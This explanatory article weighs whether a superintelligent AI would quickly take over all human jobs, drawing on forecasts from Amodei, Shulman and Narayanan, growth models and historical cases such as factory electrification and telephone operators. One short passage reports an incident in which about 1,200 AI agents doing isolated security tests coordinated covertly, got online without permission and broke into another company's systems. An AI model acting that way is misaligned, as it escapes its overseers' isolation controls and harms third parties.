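# Would a superintelligent AI quickly take over every human job?

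## What would it mean for an AI to take over every role?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would clearly outperform the best humans at practically every cognitive task. Some forecasters expect that such a system, once it existed, would soon do all the work that people are now paid to do, including work that seems to need a human, such as selling. Much of the disagreement is about how fast firms would adopt it, whether leftover human tasks would hold it back, whether customers would accept it, and whether people would still be worth hiring.

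### Superintelligence, AGI, tasks and jobs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of superintelligence in the late 1990s. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* describes an intellect that far surpasses the most gifted people at almost everything, from doing original science to showing good judgement and dealing with others socially. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind use a stricter definition in *From AGI to ASI*. They reserve the word for a system that beats large groups of experts on virtually all tasks, and their benchmark is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years.

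Outperforming each employee is easier than replacing the whole company. The economics paper *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes the two. It calls an AI "supercompetent" if it is more competent than every human in every productive domain, and "supercooperative" if output per member in a firm staffed only by AI keeps rising without limit as the firm grows. A supercompetent AI could still coordinate too poorly to run a large firm without people.

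Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a weaker and much looser term, meaning roughly an AI that can do the full range of cognitive work people do. Genewein and colleagues use it for an AI that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Seven describe what a system can do, and the eighth, "transformative AI", requires that the economy or society has actually changed. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), some researchers deliberately leave deployment out of the definition of AGI because law, ethics and safety may keep a capable system out of use.

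An announcement that AGI has arrived carries little information about employment. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", but he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed that AGI was here. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test.

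A task is one piece of work, such as fixing a bug or quoting a price. A job, or role, is a bundle of tasks together with responsibility for the result. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering it, which includes understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. He estimates in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that execution was perhaps a third of the work even before AI. By that estimate, an AI that writes every line of code takes over a large task but leaves most of the job to people.

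### What the strongest models can do

According to Genewein and colleagues, by late 2026 AI systems had proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. AI systems have done less well at office work. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?"), the Chinese commentator 吴 (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a very hard mathematics test and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which imitates real office workflows.

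### Five steps from a test score to an empty post

The claim that AI will take over a role contains at least five claims:

1. The AI can do each of the role's tasks in a test.
2. It does them reliably, and more cheaply than a person.
3. Firms use it for those tasks.
4. It does most of the work in the role.
5. No person holds the role any more.

People often run these together, and each can come true while the next stays false.

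**From a test to reliable, cheap work.** Test scores usually show how often a system succeeds, but not how it fails. Narayanan gives the example of an agent (an AI that carries out tasks by itself) with 70% accuracy. It may succeed every time on seven tasks in ten, so a firm can hand it those seven. Or it may fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, so someone has to check everything. Standard benchmarks give both agents the same score. How long an agent can work independently also depends heavily on the required success rate. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?") reports that Astra's independent working time falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the standard rises from 50% success to 80%.

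To take over every role, an AI would also have to be cheap enough, which the definition of superintelligence doesn't require. An AI could be better than people at everything and still cost more than a person for many errands. Surveys of AI researchers have tried to account for price. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), for example, asked when machines would accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".

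That wording still doesn't cover adoption. A later survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption" when estimating the date of full automation of labour. A machine can meet the feasibility standard while firms that might buy it are still waiting for legal, security or regulatory approval.

Firms can adopt AI widely but use it for only a small part of each job. Narayanan argues that an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where mistakes are expensive, and running without human supervision. A firm that wants a general-purpose agent to make decisions where mistakes are expensive therefore has a person supervise it.

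Machines can do most of the work in a role without eliminating it. A supermarket that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout machines still needs one employee to watch over them. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, uses this case to show how employment can fall when demand is fixed. Employment falls by three quarters and the machines do nearly all the scanning, but a person still deals with whatever goes wrong.

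Firms may also cut staff before an AI can do the work, or for reasons unconnected with AI. Narayanan says he and his co-author looked at layoffs attributed to AI and found that the company was under financial pressure in every case. Staff cuts alone are therefore weak evidence that AI has taken over the work.

### Amodei's ladder for software engineering

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has drawn the same distinctions for software engineering, the occupation that AI has changed most. In 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and many people took this to mean that 90% of software engineers would lose their jobs. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he called those two things "worlds apart" and listed the steps between them.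 The evidence in the last column comes from other sources.

| Rung | What remains for engineers | The record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of the lines of code | The hardest code, editing, and all work other than code | Above 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May |
| AI writes all the lines | Setting up systems, testing, reviewing, writing memos | True of some individual engineers |
| AI does 90% of tasks from end to end | The last tenth of tasks, and the choice of goals | Claude succeeded in 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding sessions in May |
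| AI does all of today's tasks | New, higher-level work, such as managing AI systems | Not reached; people still choose the goals |
| Demand for engineers falls by 90% | One post in ten | Not reached |

The Anthropic figures come from *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, and need some care. Amodei had already said in February that the company was past 90%, so even the lowest rung depends on how one counts. Another Claude model judged whether the coding sessions had succeeded. The best-known engineer who no longer writes code is Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he had not edited a line by hand since November but still checked what the model wrote.

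Automating most of a job can affect employment very differently from automating all of it. Suppose machines take over nine tenths of the labour in each unit of output. One person can then produce ten times as much, so employment depends on how much more customers want. Everyone keeps a job if customers want ten times as much, but four in five jobs disappear if they want only twice as much. According to Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, farmers did ten times more of the remaining work while machines did most of the job, and farm employment fell steeply only when machines did nearly everything.

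The share of code that an AI writes is a much weaker measure of takeover than the share of labour it does. If writing code takes a third of an engineer's time, as Narayanan estimates, an AI that writes all of it saves a third of the labour, and a 50% rise in demand for software is enough to keep every engineer busy. This fits Amodei's remark, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026), that with Claude writing 90% of the code "you need just as many software engineers". It is less clear whether demand is as elastic in other occupations. IT Brew's *‘AI code apocalypse’ hasn’t hit engineers as hard* reports the view that engineers have an "endless supply of backlog" to move on to, and that people in other functions have less.

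The main dispute is whether AI doing all of today's engineering tasks would lead to needing 90% fewer engineers. If AI does everything engineers do now, they keep their jobs only by finding new things to do, as displaced workers have in the past. Amodei doubts that this will work for long, since an AI with the general cognitive abilities of a human would be good at the new tasks too. He expects the 90% reduction to happen, but that would still leave one engineer in ten at work, so AI would not have taken over the whole role.

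### How quickly, and according to whom

Writers who say "quickly" mean very different periods, and they are often timing different events. At Davos early in 2026, Amodei estimated that AI was six to twelve months from doing most or all of the work of software engineering from end to end, Quartz reported. For the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, he gives a wider range of one to five years, because some firms will take years to adopt the technology. Narayanan thinks in decades, but he is timing the reorganisation of whole industries around AI. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the change will take months or decades. Sarma and colleagues observe that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

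Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts the debate into three loose camps. The alarmed, among whom he places Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, expect AI to replace much of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. The patient, such as Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, expect displacement to take several decades, because AI is unreliable and organisations change slowly. The excited, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more work for people than it destroys. The alarmed and the patient disagree mainly about how soon AI will become reliable and firms will use it, while the excited dispute that automating tasks leads to job losses.

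These groupings are rough. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 Amodei himself cited the principles that cheaper production can expand demand and that the slowest part of a process limits the whole, so the part of a job still done by humans becomes the constraint. The alarmed position, as Tawil states it, is a considerably weaker claim than a rapid takeover of *every* role. It concerns a large part of white-collar work, and he expects therapists, judges, construction workers and food service workers to be safe for the immediate future.

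### Why sales is a good test

Salespeople find likely customers, ask what they need, answer objections and agree terms, mostly through conversation and writing. Tawil counts sales among the job functions most exposed to AI. Sales might still resist a full takeover, because buyers often want to know who they are dealing with, and a newcomer with a better pitch lacks the record of a salesperson who has kept past promises. The software Tawil describes automates parts of prospecting and outreach, and its makers intend it to free representatives for tailored pitches, demonstrations and serious prospects. That would put sales at the stage where firms use AI and people keep the role.

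AI also already converses well. Patel recalls that in 2023 Amodei predicted that within three years it would be hard to tell an AI from a generally well-educated human in an hour's conversation. Patel thinks the prediction came true. But he had expected such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work, and it had not. He still hires people for jobs done entirely in text, because he can coach a human employee over months and has found no comparable way to improve the model. A salesperson who learns one client's habits over several years relies on the same kind of learning.

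Superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, would remove many of these doubts. It includes social skills, so it would read customers and make a case better than the best human seller. If buyers still preferred a person, it would be for a reason other than skill, such as wanting a human to hold to account or liking human company. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked researchers when a retail salesperson's work would become fully automatable, but told them to ignore any aspect of an occupation in which being human is an advantage in itself. For a juror, the survey's own example, that aspect is nearly the whole job. The survey's answers can't show how large it is for a salesperson, which depends on what buyers will accept when a machine is at least as good.

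## Why do some people expect it to happen fast?

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, has made an unusually detailed case for speed, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 and again in the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024). In the 2024 interview, he thought it more likely than not that such a transition would clearly begin within 20 years.

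Sarma and colleagues call people who expect AGI to come from larger versions of today's systems, perhaps by the late 2020s, "scaling maximalists", and they include Amodei in this group. Those they call "economic skeptics" doubt that the economy would change soon after AGI arrives, but Shulman argues that it would.

### One trained worker, copied

People learn occupations such as accounting and sales management through instruction, examples and practice. Shulman supposes an AI that can learn occupations in the same way. If its ability to learn is general, the same system can learn both law and selling, and engineers don't need a new invention for each occupation.

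Another reason is that developers can copy a trained AI. Every human expert takes decades to train, but a developer has to train an AI only once, on many thousands of chips in parallel. Each additional chip can then run a copy that works as well as the first.

The copies also work longer hours. A year has 8,760 hours, more than four times the 2,000 that a full-time employee works. At $100 an hour, a worker who never stopped would earn nearly $900,000 a year. The copies could also pool their experience. A salesperson learns from a few thousand conversations of their own, while an AI could learn from every copy's conversations. Pooling experience this way requires an AI that keeps learning on the job, an ability Patel found missing when he tried to coach one.

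An employer who hires a million copies of one AI worker also takes on a risk that a million different people don't pose, because the copies can go wrong together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents security tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

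### When AI does the AI research

AI research is also a job, so an AI that can learn any job can learn to improve AI. The more capable systems it produces could then do the next round of research, a process called recursive self-improvement. This has partly begun. According to Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

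They also estimate how large an automated research staff could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model produces roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current models. It also uses all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, leaving none for customers.

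Discoveries get harder as the easy ones are made, so a huge staff doesn't guarantee that progress will speed up. Economists describe the balance between research effort and rising difficulty with a number, *r*, which is how many times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1, because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires, and slows down when *r* is below 1.

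Chan and colleagues take estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If the averages behind those estimates hold, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. The estimates are very uncertain, since in two of the three areas the plausible range for *r* extends below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from hardware.

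That calculation assumes that AI already does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption and tracks two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Progress keeps accelerating by itself only if the return on each is above 1.

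Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so the second condition barely holds. When he varies the inputs within their uncertainty, 49% of the simulations produce a self-sustaining acceleration. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates of that rate differ tenfold. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerate this way, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

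Even odds are fair on this evidence, and perhaps generous, because Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and nobody knows how much AI could shorten them.

Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects software to improve first, because better software immediately upgrades every chip already in use, while a new chip design takes months to produce and does nothing for the old ones. Once the gains from software alone begin to run out, he expects AI to work on chips, robots and power.

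### "You would still need marketing"

Economists often object that even with unlimited research talent, a company would still need marketing, management or entrepreneurship. Shulman replies, in his interview with Wiblin and Harris, that people do all of these jobs successfully. An AI that can learn every occupation people can learn will learn these too, so the objection amounts to rejecting the premise that such an AI exists. He says he has met several capable economists who ruled out explosive growth but were picturing an AI that still failed at many jobs. Some of them later changed their minds.

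The reply's logic is sound, and it also applies to sales, since people learn to sell. Anyone who argues that an occupation is exempt because of the skill it takes has to identify a human ability that no machine could acquire, and citing "management" doesn't do that.

But the reply applies only if such an AI exists. People who doubt that the AI of 2026 could run a sales team may still be right. Even if a superintelligent AI did exist, it might not quickly take over every job it could learn. There may not be enough chips or robots for years, the AI may cost more than the person it would replace, and customers may still prefer a human seller.

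Shulman argues that employers have an incentive to replace managers in particular, because managers' high wages make the savings largest. Where the law requires a human decision, he expects a person to rubber-stamp what AI advisers have prepared. The AI would then do the work, but the person would still have a job and a salary.

### What a chip could earn

Shulman calculates that an AI chip doing skilled human work could quickly earn back its price. In 2024 an H100, then a leading AI chip, cost about $30,000, and he thinks its raw calculating speed is close to that of a human brain. Skilled workers in rich countries can earn $100 an hour. A chip that did such work at that rate would earn $30,000 in 300 hours, or twelve and a half days of continuous running. If its owner could keep spending the earnings on more chips at the same price, the number of chips would double about every two weeks.

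The exact price of the hardware hardly matters, and other assumptions in the argument are weaker. Hardware that cost ten times as much would still pay for itself in 3,000 hours, about four months.

No program available in 2024 could make an H100 do the work of a $100-an-hour professional, so the calculation describes a future AI that uses its hardware about as efficiently as a brain does. The chip also has less memory than a brain. Shulman proposes pooling about 1,000 chips to hold one very large model and running it thousands of times as often as a brain would run.

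The payback calculation also assumes a wage of $100 an hour, which skilled work earns because it is scarce. Elsewhere in the interview, Shulman imagines adding 10 million H100s to the world each year. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 44 million full-time employees, while he puts the number of Americans who earn over $100 an hour in the millions. The price of skilled work would fall well before the last chips were added. Shulman expects this, and says that an hour of a lawyer's time must become vastly cheaper relative to a piece of toast. At $10 an hour, a chip would take 3,000 hours to earn back its price, ten times as long as at $100, so later chips would pay for themselves much more slowly than the first ones.

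Chip prices also have to cover the cost of the factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. It normally recovers that cost over many years. If customers had to pay for all of it in one year, on top of the usual bill, prices would rise to about 2.4 times their level. If the whole price of an H100 rose that much, the time needed to earn it back would increase from 300 hours to about 730, or a month. Shulman is right that the investment would still be worthwhile.

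But money doesn't remove the delay. Chip plants take years to build, and in 2026 Chan and colleagues still describe better hardware as depending on "years-long manufacturing and construction cycles". Shulman argues that chipmakers build cautiously because they fear being left with idle plants, and that they lack trained engineers. He thinks guaranteed demand would remove the fear and AI would solve the shortage of engineers. He cites companies that have expanded by 30% or 50% a year for many years as precedent. Growth at those rates doubles output in roughly two to two and a half years, which supports a build-out that is fast by ordinary industrial standards but far slower than a doubling every two weeks.

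### Robots, and people as hands

Many jobs require physical work, so an AI would need robots to do them. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman gave the example of an industrial robot that costs $50,000, about what a factory worker earns in a year. He said that with excellent control software, it would work day and night, produce a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of output a year, and pay for itself within months.

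He then corrects the figure, because earning the price of a robot is different from building one. A factory normally spreads its construction cost over about ten years of production. If the whole industrial system is to double in a year, the factory has to recover most of that cost in the first year, which makes this part of the cost ten times larger. He also counts savings of tenfold or more from mass production, better designs and no longer paying people to think. He concludes that the two roughly cancel, and that the robot population would double in less than a year at first and within months later on. The increase follows from simple accounting, but he is guessing at the savings because these factories don't exist yet.

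Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, runs a similar calculation for humanoid robots. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average productivity would be worth $240,000 a year, and at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the robot population in five months would require building new factories in weeks, and they now take one to two years. Allowing for construction cost and time raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human brainwork lowers it to about a year or less. The main text gives a first doubling time of about a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years", and both are longer than Shulman's estimate of months.

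Robots are also scarce to begin with. Forethought counted fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots built by 2025, and reaching a billion would take more than 13 doublings. Forethought expects growth to become twice as fast after every one to five doublings, as manufacturers gain experience. If the first doubling takes a year, reaching a billion robots would take between two and eight years. If the first doubling takes three years, it would take three times as long.

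Shulman suggests speeding up robot production by converting the car industry. In 2023 it made more than 60 million cars, while robot makers produced hundreds of thousands of robots. Based on weight, he estimates that the same factories could make a billion human-sized robots a year. American industry took several years to make a comparable switch to military production in the Second World War, and he expects AI managers to do it faster.

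In the meantime, people would do the physical work. An AI could see and hear through a worker's phone and headset and direct each movement, so that someone with no training could do skilled construction work. Shulman estimates that physical hand motions make up only about a tenth of present work, which leaves billions of hands underused. Forethought estimates that physical output could rise about tenfold, with a doubling from better workers, a tripling from better-run companies and another doubling from office staff moving to manual jobs. How quickly that could happen would depend on regulation and on whether people could adapt to the work.

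During this stage, the fast scenario raises the demand for human manual labour. Millions of people might lose their professions within a few years but still have manual jobs, following an AI's instructions. AI would take over every role only once robots could do more manual work than all those people. Shulman thinks that could take less than a year, but the starting numbers and building times suggest several years.

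### Solar power and doubling times of months

For energy, Shulman considers how long a solar panel takes to generate the energy used to make it. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he puts this at under a year for the best panels and about two-thirds of a year for thin-film panels in equatorial deserts. He then assumes roughly another tenfold improvement, which would cut the doubling time to about a month. As evidence that this is possible, he cites the fall in panel prices from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to around $1.

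The eight-month figure deserves more weight than the one-month projection because it describes existing panels, though only in ideal places. Reaching one month would take a further improvement. The last such improvement took decades, and Shulman is counting on AI to deliver the next one quickly. Energy payback calculations also usually spread the energy used to build a panel factory over all the panels it will ever make. Shulman acknowledges that if the industry had to double every year, the first year's panels would have to account for much more of that energy.

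Governments would also have to allow the construction. Wiblin pointed out that growth on this scale could mean building thousands of nuclear power plants every few months, when the world struggles to finish a dozen a year. Shulman answers that one willing place would be enough. He thinks the United Arab Emirates would let robots build if that could multiply its income a hundredfold, and that rival powers would then fear falling behind militarily. This is a good reason to doubt that a worldwide ban would hold, but a weaker reason to expect rapid change within months, since even an eager government would have to import chips, machines and raw materials from places that may be slower.

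Shulman also uses living things to show that fast doubling is physically possible. Some cyanobacteria double in 12 hours on sunlight alone, and fruit flies, which have small brains and bodies, can multiply a hundredfold in weeks. Wiblin objected that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly. Shulman attributes this mainly to the difficulty of finding food and to the years a young animal spends learning, neither of which would hold back a well-supplied machine that can copy its skills. But these examples only set an upper limit on speed and don't show how to build a self-reproducing chip factory.

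He does accept that some steps might take time, however much intelligence is available. A crystal needs days to grow and hot metal needs time to cool. He says he has looked for a step like this that would stop rapid growth and hasn't found a good candidate.

If machines could build more machines without people, the economy would grow fast even without an explosion in AI research. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. The physical half of Shulman's argument therefore matters more for growth, but it has less direct evidence behind it than the other half.

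### Are these four separate things?

Narayanan objects to the links between the steps. In *What will be left for us to work on?* he distinguishes recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and claims that none implies another.

He points out that "self-improvement" can mean very different things. A model might propose many small changes to its own design, test them automatically and keep the ones that work, something researchers have used software to do for years. Or AI might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI. He thinks near-term self-improvement could greatly increase speed and efficiency, which are easy to measure, but doubts that it will produce humanlike creativity, which nobody knows how to score.

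Tadepalli's model supports him on the weaker kind, in which AI research only makes AI cheaper to run. In that case, the tasks that still need people eventually slow progress. A company could truthfully announce that its AI had built its own successor and still be far from having an AI that can do every job.

Skill at AI research is harder to separate from skill at other jobs when an AI is strong enough to replace every AI researcher. Such an AI would have learned one of the most demanding jobs there is, including deciding which problems are worth working on. It would be surprising if it then couldn't learn to run a sales team, though that is possible because AI research gives fast digital feedback and customers don't.

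The evidence on research judgement is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Narayanan said in July 2026 that language models seemed nowhere close to making the great leaps of scientific insight. The Navier–Stokes proof makes that claim hard to maintain for mathematics, but it fits his view that AI does well on work that others can check.

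His point about superintelligence is less relevant to jobs. He argues that no intellect could forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, and that new medicines have to wait for clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years. These constraints limit what a superintelligence could discover or deliver, but an AI could replace a weather forecaster just by matching that person's forecasts for less money. Shulman similarly says that his own argument requires little more than very large numbers of AIs that match the best humans. Limits on discovery do count against his timetable for robots and solar panels, which depends on new technology arriving quickly.

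Narayanan's argument is strongest on the economy. He thinks AI is already capable enough to transform it, but that unreliability, regulation, the work of connecting AI to existing systems, and unwritten professional know-how stand in the way. A better model doesn't automatically remove any of these obstacles. In Shulman's scenario, companies run entirely by AI gradually drive out those that rely on human decisions, so existing employers wouldn't need to reorganise, though the new companies would still need licences, data and customers. Narayanan also considers AI owning and running companies dystopian, however well the AI behaves, and wants policy to prevent it. His prediction of slow change is therefore partly a hope that governments will forbid this.

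The physical limits hardly apply to much of sales, because software could replace a representative who works by phone and email without any new robots. Chan and colleagues estimate that the computers one developer already has could run millions of expert AI workers if the software were good enough. Once such software existed, only companies, laws or customers could keep people in these sales jobs for long.

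## How long did earlier machines take to replace workers?

Earlier machines give some idea of how long companies and customers can take to adopt something that already works. Economists have closely studied four American cases: electric motors in factories, automatic telephone switches, farm tractors and cash machines. Each took decades to spread, though not always for the same reasons, and how the people or animals that had done the work fared varied greatly from case to case.

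### Electric motors in factories

London and New York had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network, and a factory probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. Yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the capacity for driving machines in American factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) puts their share at 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. The economic historian Paul David drew attention to the delay in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, hoping to convince economists that it held lessons for computing.

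A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

At first, manufacturers replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The swap saved little because fuel or electricity usually made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product. Some factories also gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. These factories typically used 20% to 25% less coal, but even if power made up 3% of a product's cost, using 25% less would lower the total cost by less than 1%.

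The large gains came from putting a motor on every machine and removing the shafts. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled a shorter distance. Cranes could move freely overhead, and belts no longer blocked the light or spread greasy dust. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and early adopters probably had the most to gain, but even a fraction of that increase was worth far more than the coal.

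Engineers knew by 1901 what electricity could do in factories, but most factories took about two more decades to put that knowledge to use. Giving each machine its own motor was expensive, because the motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor driving the same group of machines. Toolmakers had to redesign their products to take a motor, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range. Factories also generated most of their own electricity until the 1910s, when utilities began to supply it cheaply.

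David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay in electrifying factories to old plants that still worked too well to be worth replacing. A company putting up a new building could design it around electric motors, but the owner of a working steam plant had good reason to wait. One shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962.

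The productivity gains appeared in the statistics after the First World War. Output per hour worked in American manufacturing rose by 28% from 1899 to 1919, then by 72% from 1919 to 1929, according to Devine. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which points to a common cause.

Electricity probably wasn't the only cause. Relative to other prices, hourly wages were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, because the First World War and then new laws had cut off mass immigration from Europe. David and Wright think that expensive labour and the new factories reinforced each other. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2015), in *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, give electricity less prominence. They estimate that productivity across the whole economy grew more slowly between 1899 and 1941 than earlier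 studies had found, and their results are consistent with innovation coming from many sources.

When factories electrified, motors replaced steam engines, shafts and belts, but people still ran the machines. Between 1919 and 1929, manufacturing output rose by 64% while total hours worked fell by only 5%, and by 1948 total hours were a third higher than in 1929. Electrification is therefore good evidence of how long it takes to rebuild a workplace, but much weaker evidence of how long it takes to replace workers.

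### Telephone operators

Telephone switching is a closer parallel, because the machine did the same task as a person. Operators used to connect each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T, the company that dominated American telephony, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and converted its last exchange in 1978.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, ask why AT&T took so long to automate when it had plenty of capital, knew the technology well and made its own equipment. One reason is the poor quality of the early switches, which explains a good part of the first 30 years. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. The machines didn't match operators for speed and accuracy until the late 1910s.

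AT&T had also built the rest of its service around its operators, who timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who were lost. In large cities, a caller asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, and nobody could dial a name until AT&T matched letters to the numbers on the dial. Customers needed new telephones, new directories and lessons in dialing, and regulators had to approve the new prices. Preparing one exchange typically took two to three years, though the final switch from the old wires to the new ones took a few minutes.

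Feigenbaum and Gross use a small mathematical model to show why a company in this position might not automate one task at a time. Suppose billing costs 1 unit before any savings. Automating the switchboard saves 0.10, automating the billing work saves another 0.10, and doing both the same way, whether by hand or by machine, saves 0.15. Billing then costs 0.85 with everything done by hand. Automating only the switchboard raises the cost to 0.90, because the company gains 0.10 but loses the 0.15 saved by doing both the same way. Automating both lowers the cost to 0.65. On these illustrative numbers, the company shouldn't automate the switchboard alone even if the switch is free, but it gains a lot by automating both at once, provided the equipment isn't too expensive.

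Once AT&T had worked out how to convert an exchange, a town's size was the main factor in how soon it converted. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. Operators could easily handle a small town's calls, but the larger the city, the more they needed one another's help to complete each call. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had converted at least partly, compared with 7% of places outside the largest 500. The last exchange to convert served an island of about 2,000 people. Most customers waited much less than the 59 years between AT&T's first dial telephone and its last conversion, since 32% of the company's telephones had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

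A regulated monopoly might also have had little reason to hurry. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation rewarded AT&T for buying equipment, because the purchases could justify higher prices. They add that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its telephone switching, and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither case shows what competing companies would have done. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that competition would have slowed automation by splitting the market into pieces too small to repay the investment. That is plausible for switching equipment, which had large fixed costs, but less so for a technology that a firm can rent by the hour.

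The change was abrupt for the operators when it came. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that converted at different times. After a city converted, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. The company still needed operators for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and it tended to keep older and more experienced ones.

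The researchers followed about 27,000 women who already worked as operators from one census to the next. Most women changed their surname when they married, so the researchers used genealogists' online family trees to trace them. They compared the operators with other working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood, and with operators in cities that had not converted. Ten years later, operators in converted cities were less likely to have the same job or to be working at all. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

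Young women who reached working age after a conversion did better. They were as likely to have a job as earlier generations, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence that wages had fallen. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that hadn't employed such staff before, and others took lower-paid restaurant jobs. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing towns and in places where the Depression had reduced demand. So a local economy could replace the lost jobs within a decade or two, but many of the new jobs went to different people.

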